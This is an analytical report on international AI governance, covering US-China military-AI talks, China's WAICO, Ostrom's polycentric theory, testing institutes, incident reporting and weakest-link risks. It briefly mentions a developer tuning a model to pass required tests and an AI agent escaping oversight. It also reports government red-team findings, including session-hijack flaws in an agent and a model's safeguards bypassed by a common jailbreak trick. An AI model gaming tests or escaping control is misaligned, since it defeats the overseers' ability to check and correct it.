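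But it is not yet an agreement on guardrails. KJZZ points out that Trump gave no details of what the guardrails would require or when the two sides would negotiate them. The Chinese summary records what Xi thought the two countries should do, not a joint promise, and it doesn't mention guardrails. The declaration that Trump and Xi signed that day with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, covered UN reform, energy, international courts and nuclear weapons, according to STL.News' *Trump Reveals China Summit Results and AI Plans* (2026).

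The new understanding on military AI goes further than the 2024 one, which concerned only nuclear weapons. However, the White House put the 2024 understanding in writing, while VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the new one is in no written statement from the talks. Bessent also described it in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any" military decision and that AI should not act alone in "major" military actions. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

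Compliance would be very hard to check. An inspector could examine a missile and its computer without learning whether an officer has to approve each launch, because that depends on software the owner can change in an afternoon. Even an officer who does approve a launch may have had only ten seconds to consider the machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

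The United States and China kept competing throughout. Washington had tightened its rules on remote access to chips three days before the meeting, and the day after it Bessent said of the AI race, "We must stay ahead." Cui Fan, a Chinese economist, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent would probably agree, since he sees no contradiction between the two aims. He may be right about accidents and terrorism, because neither country gains when the other suffers them.

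The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported before the summit that officials would hold the next round of the US-China AI dialogue on the 27th of the month (聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). The two presidents may also meet at the G20 summit, which WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December. The summit has therefore not changed anything yet, but it is the next obvious chance to put the guardrails in writing.

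### What each government wants

The United States has backed international agreements and talks on AI in which it chose the partners or the terms. It led the San Francisco Declaration, held the G20 presidency when the group produced the Carolina Principles, and proposed much of the agenda for the talks with China. It has been much less willing to accept a body in which every country has a vote.

After the September summit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China still wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and would also keep talking to the United States. A foreign journalist had asked him whether the two countries' new AI dialogue meant that China had given up its broad approach to AI governance for the narrower American one, which concentrates on safety and warnings (Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制：愿同美方保持沟通交流*, 2026). China has also founded a World AI Cooperation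 Organization, and in November it agreed with Australia to start a separate dialogue on AI safety, governance and uses (聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*).

China's preference for the UN suits its interests because many developing countries vote with it there. More than 140 countries co-sponsored its 2024 resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. It is unclear whether China would accept strict limits on its own laboratories from a UN body, and no one has yet made China a proposal for such limits that would also bind the United States.

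The EU relies mostly on its own AI Act, but it has also signed the Council of Europe's convention and takes part in the G7 process. It is more comfortable with binding rules than the other large powers. It also has the least to lose from a limit on frontier training, because its companies train few frontier models.

The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", with principles on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

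Ball advises the United States to do the reverse, starting at home and offering other countries something to copy. Starting internationally makes some sense for Britain, because a British law would apply to few frontier developers, whereas the G20 includes the governments that can regulate nearly all of them. But Britain risks ending up with neither a law nor a compact, because a compact among G20 members needs the consent of a president who opposes "globalist regulation".

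Burnham has some common ground to build on. Human control, incident reports and outside checks also appear in Bessent's plans for the talks with China or in the accord that American companies signed at the White House. Governments agree more on what careful developers should do than on whether anyone should be allowed to require it.

Many developing countries want a say in the rules, though their leaders' speeches at the UN in September showed that they do not share one position. The talks between the United States and China give them no say, even though the results may determine which dangers their citizens face.

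### Why the agreements are so thin

Rivalry is the usual explanation, and the agreements support it. They leave out the issues that would affect the balance of power, namely military AI, training limits and access to chips. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP before the Shenzhen talks that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He also thought that being confident in the American lead made it easier for Trump to approve talks. If so, the dialogue could be in trouble when it is most needed, whenever China seems to be catching up.

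Rivalry doesn't fully explain why governments haven't agreed on more. The United States, Britain, Japan and the EU are allies or close partners, yet they haven't agreed on binding rules for frontier models among themselves. They could require the same tests before release without helping China. The United States also didn't protect any advantage over a rival by opposing the UN's scientific panel.

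Secrecy would be a serious obstacle to a stronger agreement, for the same reasons that inspections are difficult, but it has probably mattered less so far. No existing agreement needs an inspector, and negotiations on a limit have not got far enough to stall over inspections. Secrecy may already affect the incident channel, though. A government that reports an escaped agent also shows its rival something about what its laboratories can do and how well they watch their systems, so it will be tempted to wait until it is sure the other side has noticed.

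Governments also disagree about how large the risk is, even where they agree on what the dangers are. Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and he has said he would accept reasonable rules but not ones that destroy trillions of dollars of value. Someone who believes this would want a telephone line and some shared tests, but would see no reason to delay a model by three months. His agreements with Xi roughly fit that belief. Liao thinks that even for military AI there are too few concrete scenarios of how an error might start or escalate a war. Better scenarios might change minds more easily than another summit would.

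The remaining explanation, that governments think their own laws are enough, is probably not the main one. Bessent's view that laboratories must answer for their agents fits it, as does the American preference for sovereignty over global governance. But if it were the main reason, the countries with the strictest laws at home would be the least interested in international ones. The EU has the most demanding law on frontier models and is among the readiest to sign treaties, while the United States has no federal law on them and is the most reluctant. This compares only a few governments, and the EU gives up little by taking its position. Still, the US government seems to object more to binding rules on AI developers of any kind than to foreign rules in particular, and a treaty designed to respect American sovereignty would not remove that objection.

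## Can many overlapping authorities do the work of one?

National laws, testing institutes, company codes and summits already cover parts of advanced AI, though nobody is in charge of them all. Supporters of polycentric governance think such a collection can do much of what a treaty would, and start sooner. They take the idea largely from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her research on how people manage resources they hold in common.

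### Fishing spots, groundwater and police

Many economists expected people who shared a fishery to ruin it unless a government took charge or someone owned it. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom described groups that had managed without either. The fishers of Alanya, on the Turkish coast, used to fight over the best places to set their nets. To end the fighting, they listed the fishing spots, drew lots for them each September and moved along one spot every day, so that everyone had a turn at the good ones. Cheating was hard because the fisher assigned to a good spot would be there to chase intruders away.

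Ostrom had earlier studied groundwater near Los Angeles, where users pumped so much that seawater seeped in. They agreed on limits during a lawsuit, and an official called a watermaster published how much each user pumped. The groups that lasted usually had someone to check whether members kept the rules, mild penalties for a first offence and a cheap way to settle disputes.

The theory of polycentric governance came from research on cities. In the 1950s, critics thought having dozens of small governments in one metropolitan area was chaotic. Ostrom's husband Vincent and two colleagues, one of them Charles Tiebout, replied in 1961 that "many centers of decision making" could work as a system if they took each other into account. The governments might do so by competing, making contracts, or taking their conflicts to a central body.

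*Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (Ostrom, 2010) describes how Ostrom and her colleagues studied whether many police departments could do the work of one. They compared departments that served similar neighbourhoods in the same metropolitan area, and never found a large one that outperformed the smaller ones in direct services to citizens. In a further study of 80 metropolitan areas, they found that two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. But a town's police mostly protect the people who pay for them, whereas much of the benefit of an AI safeguard may go to people in other countries.

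### Acting before there is a treaty

Ostrom applied the idea to climate change after years of talks had failed to produce an effective treaty. She thought waiting for one was the riskiest course. A family that insulates its house saves money whatever other families do, and a city that reduces traffic gets cleaner air. Cities, states and companies would have to carry out any treaty anyway, so they might as well start learning which policies work.

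She attached conditions to this. People make sacrifices when they know about the problem, know who else is involved and trust that most of the others are doing their share. They find this easier in small and medium-sized groups, which need links with one another to exchange information. Larger units are still needed to deal with those who contribute nothing and with what she called local tyrants. She had no doubt that a climate treaty was also needed.

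Ostrom also listed five weaknesses of having many climate policies and no treaty. Each has a likely counterpart in AI.

| Weakness | In climate policy | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | A factory moves to a country with laxer rules | A Chinese developer rents the chips it can't import |
| Inconsistent policies | A clean technology fits the rules of too few places to be worth developing | A developer faces contradictory demands about how to train a model |
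| Poor certification | In a study of 93 projects, most of the consultants who approved them lacked the necessary knowledge | A lenient auditor approves a weak safety plan |
| Gaming | Firms earned almost twice as much from credits for destroying a waste gas as from the refrigerants they made | A developer tunes a model to pass the required tests |
| Free riding | Some governments let emissions grow and leave the cuts to others | A country without safety rules benefits from its neighbours' testing |

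Ostrom's evidence that local efforts add up to lower emissions was modest. She cited pledges by the mayors of more than a thousand American cities, but pledges don't show that emissions fell. She also credited the European Union's carbon market with a substantial reduction, citing official figures that showed emissions in 2005 were 2% below their 1990 level. The market only opened in 2005, so it can't explain much of that fall. Ostrom acknowledged that there had not yet been a major reduction in global emissions, which have risen since.

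### Who belongs to what

In *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence* (2025), Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred institutions, the fullest mapping of the AI regime complex so far. According to the summary by Guey, Bougault and colleagues in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), these institutions have no hierarchy, are concentrated in Europe and differ only slightly in what they do. This is less encouraging than what Ostrom found among American police departments, which seldom duplicated each other's work.

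Guey and colleagues, who are based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wanted to know what the institutions stand for as well as how they relate. They coded 15 of them by who may join, how much formal structure they have, and what they emphasise. For formal structure, an institution gets one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. For its emphasis, they gave it 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of several principles and calculated

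orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

An institution that scores 1 on sovereignty and development and 0.5 on the other three gets 2.5 − 1, or +1.5. The table shows eight of the 15.

| Institution | Who may join | Orientation | Formal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Countries in the region | −2.0 | 5 |
| Council of Europe convention | Countries that share certain values | −1.5 | 4 |
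| G7 Hiroshima Process | Countries that share certain values | −1.5 | 3 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Countries that share certain values | −1.0 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Any country | 0.0 | 3 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any country | +1.0 | 3 |
| African Union strategy | Countries in the region | +1.5 | 2 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed | Any country | +2.0 | 1 |

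Western-led institutions mostly admit countries with similar values and concentrate on rights and safety. None of the eight Western-led institutions in the sample makes closing the gap between rich and poor countries a central aim, while six of the other seven institutions do. This helps explain why developing countries might want another forum.

The orientation index is flawed, though, because it subtracts safety from development as if they were opposites. An institution that cares a great deal about both can get the same score as one that cares about neither. A score of +2.0 doesn't mean that the proposed Chinese organisation would ignore safety, and the action plan that China published with the proposal lists safety among its principles. The coding also rests on judgment, and nobody has yet checked whether independent coders would give the same scores.

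### China's new organisation

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Guey and colleagues wrote about it in June 2026, when it had little more than a name, a host city and a statement of purpose. They predicted that its members would mostly be developing countries missing from Western-led institutions, that it would set no political conditions for joining, and that few members would belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded by mostly rich democracies in 2020.

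Twenty-nine countries signed Waico's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes beneficial, safe and fair AI. Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon were among the first members, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out that no G7 or EU country was among the original 29.

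So far the predictions have held up well. The members are mostly developing countries, and they range from democracies to one-party states, so there is no sign of a political test for membership. Brazil also belongs to the Global Partnership, but it seems to be an exception.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of the founding members, by then 38, to approve it. The organisation's plans include harmonising technical standards, making AI systems compatible and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states. China has also promised 5,000 training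 places over five years.

Members have already met in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and called for affordable access to chips and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Poorer members may well benefit, but nothing in the announced programme would require a Chinese laboratory to test a model before releasing it.

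### Rival blocs and forum shopping

When states dislike an institution's rules and build another institution to contest them, political scientists call this competitive regime creation. Guey and colleagues think WAICO fits this description but is more likely to serve as a place where developing countries agree on a position to take to larger forums. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

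The United States leads its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply chains for AI and chips. Before the Shenzhen summit, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO (UA.News, *China calls on US to join Waico organization*). China has also invited the European Commission, but the EU had already joined Pax Silica, according to the news site Zerkalo.az. A country can belong to both, so the blocs need not be closed. But if each bloc writes its own technical standards, a Kenyan regulator might have to choose between tests that work for American models and tests that work for Chinese ones.

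Having many forums also lets governments and companies choose the least demanding one. A government under pressure to act on AI can join an organisation that imposes no safety duties and point to its membership as evidence that it has acted. Companies already find the choice confusing. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) refers to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and says companies don't know which ones to follow or which firms to hire to check that they comply.

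Their remedy is regulatory interoperability, which means deliberate overlap and consistency between different rules. For instance, two countries might write the same standard into their laws. They recognise that copying an existing rule makes the system simpler but also entrenches the rule, while writing a new one may improve on the old but adds to the confusion. Google's charitable arm funded their work, and large companies have an interest in consistent rules, but so do regulators with as few as three employees.

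### Testing each other's models

Ostrom's conditions require authorities to know what the others are doing. For frontier models, the best-developed link between authorities is government testing institutes. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. A year later, they formed a network with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China's nearest equivalent to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is not a member.

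In their first joint exercise, in 2024, members tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 and found that apparently minor differences in method could change the results. In the next exercise, they tested two open-weight models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, which an institute testing only in English would have missed.

The British and American institutes have also tested models before release. In December 2024, they published results for OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of the American institute's 40 cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model tested. In 2025, the two institutes examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could use a computer. According to OpenAI, the American institute found two security flaws that together let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time.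 The British institute focused on safeguards against biological misuse and sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in them.

How much a second tester adds depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw and each of three institutes has a 60% chance of finding it. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 94% (1 − 0.4³). If all three run the same tests in the same way, that chance may be no higher than 60%.

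This complicates the case for mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts another's assessment instead of repeating it. American and EU regulators do this for inspections of medicine factories. They first spent years checking each other's inspectors, and drug companies now face fewer duplicate visits. There seems to be no comparable agreement for frontier models. Such an agreement would save developers time and help countries without their own testers, but each country that accepted a foreign result would lose a chance to find what the first tester missed. Mutual recognition therefore makes more sense for paperwork and routine checks than for tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Institutes can run those tests at the same time, so a second opinion need not delay the release.

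Shared technical standards are a middle way, because they let testers compare results even when they don't accept each other's conclusions. Members of the World Trade Organization are already supposed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. But standards bodies are slow, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the standards weren't ready. Those standards cover products that engineers understand far better than frontier models.

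### Who hears about an accident?

Aviation has a common procedure for accidents. If a plane crashes, the country where it happened must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where the airline is based. All of these countries can take part in the investigation.

The several systems for reporting AI incidents have different deadlines. New York's deadline is shorter than California's, and the EU's code of practice allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a common format for incident reports with 29 items of information, but governments don't have to use it.

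The breach of the Australian health portal shows how an incident can fall outside all of these arrangements. California's law was already in force, but it mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so it probably didn't apply. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to tell California's emergency services office, which has no duty to notify the Australian government. A rule like the one in aviation would close this gap with little added burden, since it would only have to require the government that receives a report to pass it on to any country whose people or computers the incident affected.

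### One release, many authorities

A hypothetical Californian developer has signed the White House accord and the EU's code of practice, and plans to release a new frontier model worldwide in early 2027. Several authorities may look at the model or the company's account of it.

| Authority | What it may examine | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| US government | The model itself, for up to 30 days, if the company agrees | Ask for changes, or suspend foreign access with export controls |
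| UK AI Security Institute | The model itself, if the company agrees and Washington doesn't object | Report flaws to the company |
| European Commission | The company's safety report, and the model if the Commission decides to evaluate it | Fine the company, or restrict or recall the model in the EU |
| California and New York | Published safety plans and incident reports | Seek penalties of $1 million, or up to $3 million for repeated violations in New York |
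| Private auditor under the accord | The company's controls | Report to a committee of the board |
| OECD | The company's answers to a questionnaire | Publish them |

Overlapping authorities give some protection if any one of them fails. If American officials rush their review, British testers may still find a dangerous flaw, and if the company ignores the testers, the EU can keep the model off the European market. The company would then have a strong reason to fix the flaw for everyone.

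But the institute most likely to find the flaw can't block the release, while the Commission can act only within the EU and may know less about the model. None of these arrangements generally requires an authority that discovers a danger to warn the others. The first two examinations also depend on the developer's consent. Most of the authorities become involved around the time of release, by which point the developer may have been using the model internally for months.

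Chinese regulators would assess an open-weight model from a Chinese developer if the company offered it to the public in mainland China. The EU's rules would apply if the company put it on the European market. Officials in Washington and London might not see the model before release, but they could download and test it afterwards. The American institute did this with models from DeepSeek in 2025. It reported that one of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The institute belongs to a rival government, but anyone with the hardware could repeat the test. The model's weights were already public when the institute tested it, so it could not be recalled.

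Overlapping authorities still leave some jobs uncovered. *Global Governance of AI*, a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, divides international governance into seven parts, such as safety standards and benefit sharing. It lists no existing initiative that covers emergency response or compliance. The US-China incident channel has since made a start on emergency response, but it connects only two governments, and a warning is of limited use without a plan for responding to it.

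### When one defector is enough

Critics object that polycentric governance suits problems in which every contribution helps. If half the world's cities cut their emissions, the world warms less. But if four out of five countries protect the weights of a dangerous model and thieves steal them from the fifth, everyone is exposed to the risk.

Better practice can still help with such weakest-link problems. Suppose five countries each have an independent 80% chance of keeping their developers' weights safe. The chance that all five succeed is only 33% (0.8⁵). If joint exercises and shared standards, which don't require a treaty, raised each country's chance to 95%, the chance that all five succeed would rise to 77%. However, one careless country can make the others' efforts almost worthless. If the fifth country's chance stayed at 10%, raising the other four from 80% to 95% would lift the overall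 chance only from about 4% to 8%.

Supporters reply that overlapping rules can gradually produce a common minimum standard that covers even the laggard. Their best example is the safety plans that companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish, since the EU and several American states now require versions of them. Companies on both sides of the main political divide have made such promises. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the Seoul commitments, and that December seventeen Chinese companies signed similar ones drawn up by a domestic industry alliance. If China turned these into law, the countries with nearly all the frontier developers would have much the same basic rule without having negotiated a treaty.

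That would be useful, but publishing a plan takes little effort and gives a rival no advantage. Nothing comparable has happened with delays before release or limits on training, where a country that complies may fall behind one that doesn't. Agreement on easy measures could even make demanding ones less likely, if governments can cite a long list of declarations as proof that they have acted.

Ostrom's own cases suggest that AI governance lacks two things, mutual monitoring and time to correct violations. The fishers of Alanya could see each other's boats, met every day and could drive off a cheat the next morning, before he had done much damage to the stock. The United States and China can't see into each other's laboratories, and one secret training run might do irreversible harm. The testing institutes could supply some of the monitoring, but China isn't in their network and the United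 States isn't in WAICO. A small joint test of an open-weight model would be an easy way to begin connecting the two groups, because neither side would have to reveal any secrets.
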